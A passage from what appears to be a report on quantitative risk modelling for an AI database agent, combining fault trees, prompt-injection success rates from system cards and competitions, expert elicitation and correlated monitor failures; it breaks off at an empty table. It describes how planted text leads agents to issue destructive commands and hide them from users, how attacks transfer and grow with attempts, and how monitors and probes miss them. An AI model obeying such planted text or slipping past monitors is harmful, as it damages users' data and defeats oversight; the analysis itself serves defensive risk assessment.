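The tree separates how often attacks occur, P(I), from how often they succeed, P(J). P(I) depends on who wants to harm the company and whether they expect to gain from an attack, so testing the agent can't measure it. Testers can measure P(J), but only for an attacker with a specified skill level and number of attempts.

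### How success grows with the number of attempts

In the company's own test, the agent obeyed planted text in 2% of single attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At 2% per attempt, this gives 18% after 10 attempts and 64% after 50. As with the agent's retries against the monitor, the true figure is lower if attempts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and higher if the attacker learns from each failure. Here are three invented cases that would all have given the company about the same result in its test of single attempts:

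| What lies behind the 2% | After 1 attempt | After 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of tasks give way half the time, the rest never | 2% | 4% |
| Every attempt has an independent 2% chance | 2% | 64% |
| The chance starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 points with each attempt | 2% | 90% |

Some developers now publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. An attack success rate is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets compromised within a stated number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on tests of Opus 4.5 in which the security firm Gray Swan used strong attacks. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 from its system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model. The figures for Opus 5 come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card, and those for Fable 5 come from Anthropic's *System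 Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1.

| Model and test, without added safeguards against planted text | Success per attempt | Targets that fell | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 attempts | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
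| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 32.5% after 200 | 67% |
| Fable 5, attacks from competitions | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |

The formula's figure is too high in every row, and the gap grows with the number of attempts, probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. In the Opus 5 test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, all in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In each of the other 27 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed.

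These results are weak evidence about attackers who adapt to the agent. In the tests of Opus 5 and Fable 5, the testers used attacks that came from work on other models and did not adjust them to the model under test. An analyst can therefore use the published curves for an attacker who tries a fixed set of attacks, but not for one who studies the agent.

### What the competitions measured

Human attackers do learn, and competitions can measure how often they succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In each of the 41 scenarios, the agent had an ordinary task, such as sorting emails or fixing code, and the participant could insert text in one place. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action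 and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus 4.5 in 13.

Neither rate can serve as P(J) as published, because both require the agent's final answer to hide the harmful action, while J occurs whenever the agent issues a destructive command. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions for its final answer in roughly half of those. For Opus 4.5, the published figures imply a harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. The rates also depend on which attempts are counted. Participants could see the agent's response before asking for a verdict, and they asked for one on only a quarter of their attempts. Successes were 3.2% of all attempts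 but 12.8% of those submitted for judging.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, because participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, while most real attackers would know less. But the rates also average over beginners and failed experiments, and a few skilled participants influenced the results disproportionately, so a skilled attacker could do much better than the average.

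An attacker could raise the success rate further by reusing an attack that has already worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had originally worked against, at least half succeeded again. At 0.5% per attempt, finding an attack that works on Opus 4.5 would take about 200 attempts on average. P(J) for that attack is then around 50% or more, a hundredfold increase even though the agent hasn't changed.

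Attacks also carry over to other targets. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For most models, successes grew roughly linearly with attempts, but for some they grew faster when participants found attacks of this kind. P(J) for the database agent could therefore jump if someone discovers such an attack while targeting another company's product.

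*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. The paper also reports average success rates of 27.1% for planted text, 5.7% for direct requests, and 12.7% overall. The overall average is nearly four times 3.4%, so the two figures must use different denominators, which an analyst would have to identify before using either figure. On a subset of the contest's data, the success rate approached 100% for most models within 10 queries.

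### The same model under a stronger attacker

Developers can replay attacks from competitions against newer models. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, all of which had worked on many models. An attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. After 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

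The measured chance of a successful attack on an unchanged model can rise as the collection of attacks grows. In July, Anthropic reported a 2.0% chance that an attack on Opus 5 would succeed within 15 attempts. In September it reported 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. The September test also passed some requests to an older model, but Anthropic found that this made little difference for two similar models, so the new attacks and scenarios probably explain most of the rise.

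Anthropic reports results only for models that participants had not targeted in the competitions, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than other models. This makes the comparison between models fair, but the results are optimistic for a fault tree because attackers can target the database agent for as long as the company runs it.

A second test used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on older models. It made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then repeated the test with a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. The probes in the last column are filters that check incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. All the results are for models that reason before answering.

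| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |

Opus 5's rate rose from 2.7% to 90.9% when only the attacker changed. Its ranking against Fable 5.1 also reversed, so the earlier test did not reliably show which of the two would resist better. Anthropic stresses that this threat model is highly permissive. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, whereas a real attacker would know the target less well and would risk detection with every attempt. The 90.9% is therefore a poor forecast for attacks on the database agent, but the increase shows that a low rate against one attacker is weak evidence of a low rate against another.

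The probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 by a factor of five, but attacks still succeeded in every scenario within 200 attempts. The probes would therefore greatly benefit a company that expects one attempt per target, but would provide almost no benefit to one that expects 200.

The Fable 5.1 row includes requests that Fable 5.1 did not answer. When a separate classifier flagged a request as possible misuse for hacking, it sent the request to the older Opus 4.8, which answered instead. In the stronger test, all the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard against hacking misuse had sent many requests to a model that was easier to attack. An analyst needs P(J) for the whole service that the customer uses, including any such substitution, because the rate for the model named on the contract may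 be quite different.

Some published attack success rates are zero. For example, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each, when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats this as a near-solution, but notes OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. If each scenario counts as one trial, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which the same attackers would succeed. This bound does not apply to better attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) documents how adaptive attacks, which change in response to a defence, have overturned published defence results.

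### A population with an assumed share of attackers

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, combine attack frequency and attack success in one estimate. They consider a chat model with a large population of users, of whom a fraction η are attackers, and estimate the chance of a jailbreak, in which the model gives an answer that its safety rules forbid. They assume that ordinary users contribute almost nothing:

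P(jailbreak) ≈ η × P(jailbreak, given an attack)

In the database agent's tree, η would correspond to P(I) and the second factor to P(J).

The attacks came from one automated attacker, which held conversations of 20 turns with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 2,016 topics, roughly half of them harmful. A judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, decided which answers were jailbreaks. The method then estimates the probability as follows:

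1. Record the judge's internal activations for each answer.
2. Find the direction in which these activations vary most, and score each answer by how far along it lies towards the jailbreaks.
3. Use multilevel splitting on the scores to estimate the probability that an answer passes a chosen threshold.
4. Correct for the mismatch between passing the threshold and being a jailbreak. The correction multiplies the estimate by the share of answers above the threshold that are jailbreaks, and divides it by the share of jailbreaks that are above the threshold.

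The score comes from data instead of from the analyst, which would help when an agent's near-failures are hard to describe. But the choice of score greatly affects accuracy. One type that did well in an experiment with images of handwritten digits had an average error of 57% on the jailbreaks, compared with 2.6% for the best type.

That 2.6% is the average difference from reference values, for η between 0.1% and 10%. The reference values came from a finite number of conversations and were uncertain by about 28%, so the estimates could be much further than 2.6% from the truth, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. When they tried the method on a second collection of attacks, using the correction from the first, the estimate was about 42% too low. After they recalculated the correction from labelled examples of the new attacks, the error fell to 2.9%. A company would not have such examples of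 a new kind of attack until the attack had happened or its testers had thought of it.

The method's mathematical guarantee is that, under its assumptions and with 95% confidence, the estimate is no more than 20 times the true probability. The paper calls this an upper bound, but it only limits how far the estimate can be too high. A safety case needs a limit on how far the estimate can be too low. The guarantee doesn't provide one, so the true probability could still be far above the estimate.

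The assumed value of η affects the answer much more than any of these errors. In the first collection, attacks succeeded between 5% and 25% of the time, depending on the turn, and a rate that high can be measured by counting successes in a few hundred attacks. The overall probability is tiny only because the formula multiplies this rate by a small η. If η were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the result would be ten times lower. Wang and colleagues treat η as a description of a scenario, not a measurement, and they list the simple scaling as a limitation. Splitting would be more useful where attacks themselves almost never succeed.

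The second factor depends just as heavily on which attacks are in the collection. An error of 2.6% is small compared with the change in Opus 5's results when Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker.

### Three ways to enter attacks in the tree

The simplest option is to set I to 1 and report a conditional result. With P(J) at 2% for one attempt and P(M) at 3%, the chance of losing data is 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.06%, for each ticket that contains planted text. This requires no guess about attackers' plans, and it lets the company compare two designs of the agent under the same attack. The company can also work backwards from its target of 10⁻⁷ per task, which would allow at most about 170 attacked tickets a year out of a million, and fewer if the agent also makes destructive mistakes by itself. The company may find it easier to judge whether it could face more than 170 attacked tickets than to estimate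 the number.

The 0.06% probability is conditional on an attack, so it can't be added directly to the probability for the unprompted branch. Multiplying it by a million tickets would predict 600 losses a year, which would be right only if every ticket contained an attack.

The second option is to state P(J) for a capped number of attempts, as the system cards do. One attempt might represent a mass mailing, and 50 a determined individual. The company can partly enforce the cap, for example by suspending an account after the monitor blocks a command from one of its tickets. An attacker could still open more accounts or practise on another product that uses the same model. Because the cap only limits attempts on the company's own system, testers should estimate P(J) using attackers who were allowed to prepare elsewhere.

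With a cap, the analyst has to keep the units straight. Suppose 20 attackers a year send 50 tickets each, which makes 1,000 attacked tickets out of a million:

| Unit | How often I occurs | P(J) | Result in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 1,000 tickets | 2% | 20 obeyed tickets |
| Attacker | 20 attackers | 64% | About 13 attackers who succeed at least once |
| Mixed by mistake | 1,000 tickets | 64% | 640, about thirty times too many |

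P(M) also has to cover the same unit as the agent's failure probability, here a series of 50 attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 gets past both the agent and the monitor is 3.0%. Multiplying the 64% chance of getting past the agent at least once by the monitor's 3% miss rate for a single command gives only 1.9%, because it ignores attackers who get past the agent more than once.

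The third option is to estimate a range for P(I) by expert judgment. If the company thinks that between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 tickets contain planted text, the attack branch contributes between 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 6 × 10⁻⁷ per task. Only this option produces a figure that the company can add to the unprompted branch and compare with its target. Here the range runs from far below the target to six times the target, so it does not show whether the agent meets it. Obtaining such a range from experts is a separate problem.

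A range for P(I) alone would also be too narrow, since P(J) varies with the attacker by at least as much. The two tend to rise together, because once an attack is known to work, more people use it and each use is more likely to succeed. An analyst who combines a typical P(I) with a typical P(J) will miss the years in which both are high.

A reasonable report on the database agent would give the conditional results for one attempt and for 50, and use the range for P(I) only to see which decisions depend on the value of P(I). If the company would restrict the agent's permissions at both ends of the range, it does not need a better estimate to make that decision.

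Whichever option it chooses, the company should not reuse the P(M) from its earlier test. Its testers wrote those 200 destructive commands without trying to fool the monitor, whereas an attacker has reason to look for commands that the monitor misses. A safeguard's miss rate can also vary widely. Judging by the stronger Shade attacker's success rates with and without the probes, the probes missed about 20% of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 5 and 81% of those that would have worked on Sonnet 5. It would be safer to run the attacks with the monitor on and count the destructive commands that reach the database, which measures J and M together.

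### Whether probability suits a strategic opponent

All three options treat an attack as a random event, like a valve sticking, but an attacker makes decisions, possibly after looking at the defences. If the company removes the monitor to save money because it judges P(I) to be low, attackers have more reason to try, and the estimate that justified removing it is no longer accurate.

The same problem affects the usual way of setting priorities from a fault tree. Suppose that 90% of planted text arrives in tickets and 10% in attached files, and that both kinds are equally likely to work. In a tree with fixed probabilities, blocking the ticket route removes 90% of the risk, but it removes none if the attackers switch to attached files. On this view, the company should choose the design against which the best attack would do the least harm.

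This objection is convincing for P(I) but much less so for P(J). Testers can measure the share of attempts that succeed if they hold constant the agent, the attacker's methods and the number of attempts. Comparing an attacker's best options also requires those success rates. In addition, not every attacker studies the target. The July system card points out that a single piece of text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing a victim. The frequency of such untargeted attacks might be stable enough for a company to estimate from its own logs, at least for a few months.

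For targeted attacks, the company should judge P(I) afresh for each design instead of carrying one value across. It could also rely less on either number. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it. If the agent's database account can remove or overwrite only one record at a time, no attacker, however skilled, can use planted text to make the agent delete a whole table with one command. The agent could still destroy records one by one, so the company would also need to limit the total. The tree would then need a probability that somebody had set those permissions wrongly, which depends far less on the attacker's skill.

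## Numbers from expert judgement, earlier models and human-error data

Testing the database agent cannot show how often attackers will plant text, whether a person who approves the agent's commands would notice a destructive one, or whether an engineer will set the database permissions wrongly. An analyst can estimate the probabilities of such events by asking experts or using general data on human error. For the agent's own failures, the analyst can supplement a short test with the record of an earlier model.

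### Asking experts for a range

Structured elicitation means collecting experts' judgements by a fixed procedure that others can check. (It has nothing to do with a model's elicitation probability.) The procedure that Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, describes also tests the experts. For event I, it would go like this:

1. Write a question that records could settle, such as "Of the next million tickets, how many will contain text planted to make the agent issue a command?"
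2. Ask each expert for three numbers. The expert should think that the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.
3. Ask for the same three numbers on ten or more calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. One might be how many phishing emails the company's filter will block next month.
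4. Count how many true answers fall in each of the four intervals that the three numbers create. For a well-calibrated expert, the shares should be about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
5. Give each expert a calibration score for matching those shares and an information score for narrow ranges. The product of the two is the expert's weight.
6. Average the experts' probability distributions for the real question, using these weights.

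The calibration score comes from a significance test. With N questions, observed shares s and expected shares p, the analyst calculates:

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, according to the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are the scores for three invented experts who each answered ten questions. Each expert's misses are split evenly between too high and too low, and their hits are split evenly above and below the middle number.

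| True answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

Narrow ranges cannot make up for a bad calibration score. Even with twice the first expert's information score, the third expert would get less than 1% of the first's weight. The analyst also drops experts below a cut-off, choosing the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the calibration questions.

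Suppose the company's experts together give a 5% chance that fewer than 10 tickets in a million are attacked and a 5% chance that more than 1,000 are. The company then takes P(I) to be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 per task. These invented figures replace the wider illustrative range in the previous section.

Asking the experts only for a "best guess" would have left it unclear whether they meant the most probable value, the median or the mean. If their distribution for the number of attacked tickets is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, these values are 14, 100 and about 270, respectively. The expected number of losses depends on the mean, but experts tend to report the most probable value, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

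### How well calibrated experts are

Individual experts often do badly on calibration questions. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine clinicians answered 14 calibration questions, and only two scored above 0.05. Both were surgical residents, and together they received 93% of the performance weight. Pooled estimates of 30-day mortality ranged across the cases from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights, and from 11.9% to 50.8% with performance weights. Roger Cooke, who devised the method, argues in *Resources* that forecasting skill does not correlate with citations or status.

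Combining experts' estimates helps, particularly when the experts give whole distributions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Compared with averaging the experts' medians, averaging their distributions with equal weights and taking the median gave predictions that were 46% better, and adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. A 2019 draft gives 29% and 58%, so the added benefit of performance weighting is uncertain. In both versions, at least half of the total improvement came from using distributions.

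Averaging more experts' point forecasts may not improve the estimate much. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors of such forecasts appear very fat-tailed, meaning that huge errors are fairly common. The average may therefore never converge, however many experts the company asks.

The evidence for performance weights is partly circular. Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that those comparisons used the method's own score and the same questions that had set the weights. Eggstaff and colleagues ran a fairer test on 62 studies, using some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score them. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"*, which defends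 the method, presents their results as clear support for it.

Equal weights tended to give better calibration but much wider ranges in a study of foodborne disease with 112 sets of judgements, according to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*. The least accurate experts typically gave the narrowest ranges, so a company that picks the security consultant who sounds most confident may be picking one of the least accurate.

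Ten calibration questions are also too few to rank experts reliably. The invented expert whose 90% ranges missed four out of ten answers would pass a 0.05 cut-off, although such ranges should miss only one in ten. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

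Related questions make the problem worse. If all ten concerned the same month's security logs, one unexpected wave of phishing could push every answer above the experts' ranges, and well-calibrated experts would score badly. In Calleo's simulations with dependent questions, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. He estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

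An expert with a perfect score could still be wrong about I. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* notes that nobody can validate the answers to the real questions until the outcomes are known. Someone who predicts phishing volumes well may know little about attacks on agents, which have a much shorter history.

### From benchmark results to probabilities

Experts can also estimate how risk changes as AI systems improve. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a six-step method for this, tested mainly on criminals who use AI to carry out cyberattacks:

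1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step and the damage.
3. Estimate these values for a world without AI help, from incident reports and other records.
4. Choose a benchmark relevant to each value and rank its tasks by difficulty.
5. Ask experts what each value would be if a given task were the hardest that the attackers' AI could reliably solve. Repeat this for about five tasks.
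6. Draw values at random from the experts' distributions many times to get a distribution for the total harm.

Each expert gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers. Unlike Cooke's method, this one gives every expert equal weight, regardless of how well calibrated they are.

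In the application to nine cyber scenarios, Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists and recruited nine. These experts gave estimates for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm, because it alone required 50 estimates from each person, covering ten values at five levels of difficulty. Some answers were odd. One expert put a value at a third of its level without AI, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task.

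Language models made most of the other estimates. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert personas and compared its answers with those of the human experts on the ransomware scenario. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The differences multiplied through the scenario, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

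The company would estimate the probability P(I) from the number of attackers and the number of tickets each one sends. The human experts also disagreed most about quantities of this kind. Agreement between people and models on the chance that an attack step succeeds is therefore little reason to trust a model's estimate of P(I).

Modelled risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to the language model, which predicted that AI tools would hinder some attackers and replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, lowering the averages. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

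An analyst could at least score the language models as Cooke scores people, using questions whose answers are known. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested this approach. Cooke's weights did not perform best on every measure, but they helped most when some of the models were unreliable. Scoring would not solve a deeper problem, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts. Language models would be estimating the risks of systems built in the same way as themselves, and a more capable model might bias its answers.

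### Bands instead of point estimates

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) accept that experts must make such estimates but want them to be less precise. They argue that nuclear engineers can calculate a plant's risk from the failure rates of its parts, but that a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates and may fail in ways its designers never listed. They therefore ask assessors to choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

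Bands would stop the company from reporting P(I) as 2.66 in 10,000, but they can be too coarse for a decision. The earlier limit of about 170 attacked tickets a year falls inside the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, so an assessor who chose that band could not tell whether the company would meet its target.

The workshop did not settle how to validate either kind of estimate. The modelled catastrophes have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues observe that waiting for them would defeat the purpose. They suggest checking individual parts of a model against experiments and listing its assumptions, so that analysts know when to revise the model. For P(I), one assumption might be that nobody has published a working attack on the company's ticket system. If somebody publishes one, the company should repeat the elicitation.

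### Borrowing from an earlier model

For A, the company may have the failure record of the agent's previous version. It can use this record as a prior but give it less than full weight, because the new version may behave differently. Statisticians call one form of this a power prior. If the old version failed 12 times in 200,000 tasks and the company gives the record a weight of 0.1, it counts as 1.2 failures in 20,000 tasks.

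The table adds 3,000 clean tests of the new version, starting from the Jeffreys prior. All the data are invented.

| Weight on the old record | Estimate of P(A) per 100,000 tasks | 95% upper limit per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 18 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 |

Even at a tenth of its weight, the old record supplies most of the evidence, which is dangerous if the update has made the agent worse. If the new version's true rate were 50 per 100,000, it would have a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The company would then report an upper limit of 18 per 100,000, well below the true rate. Without the old record, the limit would have been 64 per 100,000, which is above the true rate.

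The company can't determine the discount factor from the old data, but it could look at how much the rate changed in earlier updates. Some of the rates in OpenAI's records more than tripled from one model to the next, so a sensible prior would allow for at least a threefold change in either direction. A discount factor handles such changes poorly, because it gives the old record less weight but leaves the estimate centred on the old rate.

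Retraining can also change which tickets cause failures. A developer may train the new model on examples of the old one's mistakes, so it passes the old tests but fails on tickets that nobody has tried. Or the new model may split a job into many more commands, which gives the monitor more chances to miss one. In such cases the old record describes a different event, so applying a discount factor to it cannot correct the estimate.

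### Human error rates

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make mistakes at work. In its simplest form, the analyst takes a base error rate for a type of task and multiplies it by factors for the conditions:

P(error) = base rate × factor for time × factor for stress × factor for training

SPAR-H, a method developed for US nuclear regulators, starts with an error probability of 1 in 100 for working out what is wrong and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. An engineer who sets database permissions from a checklist is carrying out an action, so the estimate starts at 1 in 1,000. If a confusing settings page doubled the error rate, the estimate would be 1 in 500. A second engineer who checks the settings could lower it.

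Now suppose the company adds a person who must approve every bulk change, and wants the chance that this person approves a destructive command. Recognising one is closer to diagnosis, so the base rate is 1 in 100. With invented factors of 10 for rushed decisions, 2 for stress and 10 for poor training, the product is 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with several bad conditions, where F is the product of the factors:

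P(error) = base rate × F / (base rate × (F − 1) + 1)

This gives 0.67. The estimate has risen from 1% to 67% entirely because of three judgements about working conditions.

These factors leave out what may be the approver's biggest problem, which is that a person who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. At the earlier failure rate of 150 per 100,000 bulk changes, only about one request in 670 would be destructive. A base rate for nuclear operators responding to an alarm is a poor guide to an approver in that position.

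The company could plant destructive requests in the queue, with execution disabled, and count how many the approver lets through. But planting 200 of them at the natural rate of one in 670 would take 134,000 approvals, or more than two and a half years of bulk tickets. Planting them more often would be quicker, but it might make the approver more alert than usual and so make the measured miss rate too low.

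The factors used to adjust a human operator's base error rate, such as those for long tasks or unclear instructions, describe people and can't be assumed to apply to an AI agent. A model does not get tired after a thousand tickets, and an "urgent" request may raise or lower its error rate. That rate can also depend on things that hardly affect people, such as the format of a prompt.

The structure could still be useful with new data. In the earlier invented example, a database time-out made a destructive command 100 times as likely. The company could measure such a factor by running the same tickets with and without time-outs. It would also have to test conditions in combination, since two conditions that each make a failure 10 times as likely may not make it 100 times as likely together. It would have to check the factors again after each change of model.

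### Whether to use judged numbers at all

Some analysts would draw the tree and leave out any number that rests on judgement. Khlaaf's objection to software failure rates is consistent with this approach. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop shared part of the concern, warning that when data are sparse, a more detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy, with results that depend heavily on poorly grounded assumptions. A tree without numbers can still show which improvements would reduce risk. For example, M appears in both of the database agent's minimal cut sets, so a better monitor reduces the risk from both the agent's own mistakes and attacks.

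Murray and colleagues agree that building the structure is valuable in itself, but they argue that numbers make disagreements visible and predictions testable. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, analysts know something is wrong with the model, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is much harder to refute.

If the company leaves P(I) blank, it is still making a judgement about it. Deploying the agent in the belief that the agent meets the 10⁻⁷ target assumes that attackers will plant text in fewer than about 170 tickets a year. If the company writes this assumption down, the security team can say whether they believe it.

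The critics are right to doubt the precision, though. If P(J) is 2% and P(M) is 3%, the experts' range for P(I) implies a 36% chance that attacks alone would push the risk above the target. Lowering the bottom of the range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, which few experts could rule out, reduces that chance to 21%. The company should not base anything on the difference between 36% and 21%, but both figures are too high for it to claim that it has met the target.

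## Combining uncertain and dependent estimates in the tree

The company now has an estimate or a range for every basic event in the database agent's tree. The probability of losing data is close to P(M) × [P(A) + P(I) × P(J)]. The simplest calculation uses the observed shares of failures (0% for A, 2% for J and 3% for M) and the experts' range for I, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. For a million tasks a year, the expected number of losses is then:

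lowest: 1,000,000 × 0.03 × (0 + 0.00001 × 0.02) = 0.006

highest: 1,000,000 × 0.03 × (0 + 0.001 × 0.02) = 0.6

The company's target of 0.1 losses a year falls inside this range, and the whole hundredfold spread comes from I. But setting A to zero removes the agent's own mistakes from the tree, and the calculation ignores the uncertainty in J and M.

### Carrying the uncertainty through the gates

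In a tree of AND and OR gates, raising the probability of a basic event can never lower the probability of the top event. An analyst can therefore find the highest result by setting every event to the top of its range, and the lowest by setting every event to the bottom. With the 95% upper bounds from the tests (0.10% for A, 3.4% for J and 5.8% for M) and I at 1 in 1,000, the result is:

1,000,000 × 0.058 × (0.001 + 0.001 × 0.034) = about 60 losses a year

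That is a hundred times the highest raw estimate. The agent's own mistakes, which the raw estimate left out, account for 58 of the 60, and attacks account for the other two.

The estimate of 60 losses a year depends on all three bounds holding at once, so we can't assume 95% confidence in it. Each test has up to a 5% chance of producing a bound that is too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most the sum, 15%, even if the tests are related. The three bounds therefore hold together with at least 85% confidence. The company could raise this to 95% by calculating each bound at 98.3% confidence, which gives 0.14% for A, 3.8% for J and 6.7% for M, and about 94 losses a year. Neither figure covers the chance that I is above 1 in 1,000, which rests on the experts' judgement.

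Setting every estimate to its upper bound is also pessimistic, since A, J and M are unlikely to all be that high. Instead, the analyst can give each event a probability distribution, draw one value from each, calculate the result, and repeat this thousands of times. With the Jeffreys prior for A, J and M, and the experts' distribution for I, the average is about 5.6 losses a year. The median is a little over 2, and about one draw in 20 gives more than 22. With uniform priors the average is about 12, so the choice of prior still changes the average by a factor of about two.

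A simulation can give wrong results if it treats related uncertain values as independent. Suppose the company installs two copies of the same monitor, whose misses are independent but whose unknown miss rate is the same. Each trial should draw one miss rate and square it, because if the rate is high for one copy, it is high for both. Drawing two separate rates would make the average chance of a double miss about 13% too low. For a component that had never failed in testing, the result would be about a third of the correct value. The simulation should also draw I and J together, because a widely known attack raises both.

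### Why safeguards fail together

So far the calculation assumes that the monitor's 5.8% bound applies to the agent's own mistakes. That may be false if the monitor and the agent share a model, a prompt or data. A model that writes a mistaken command may also approve it when checking it, a problem Reid and colleagues call "monoculture collapse". An error in a shared prompt or record can also cause both to fail. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents can reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently. A voter that uses the same model as the agents it compares has the same weakness.

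*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the probability that all safeguards fail can depend on whether their failures are correlated. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided. The paper compares seven alignment techniques and tentatively concludes that many could fail under the same conditions, although its analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate any failure rates.

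Two safeguards can fail together even if they share no parts, because some inputs are hard for both. Suppose 10% of destructive commands are disguised as routine work. Two separately built monitors each miss 30% of the disguised commands, independently of each other, and none of the rest, so each misses 3% overall. The share of destructive commands that both miss is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.9%. This is ten times the 0.09% we would get by treating their misses as independent across all destructive commands.

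Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint misses for the kind of monitor the company uses by testing several safeguards on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
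|---|---|---|---|
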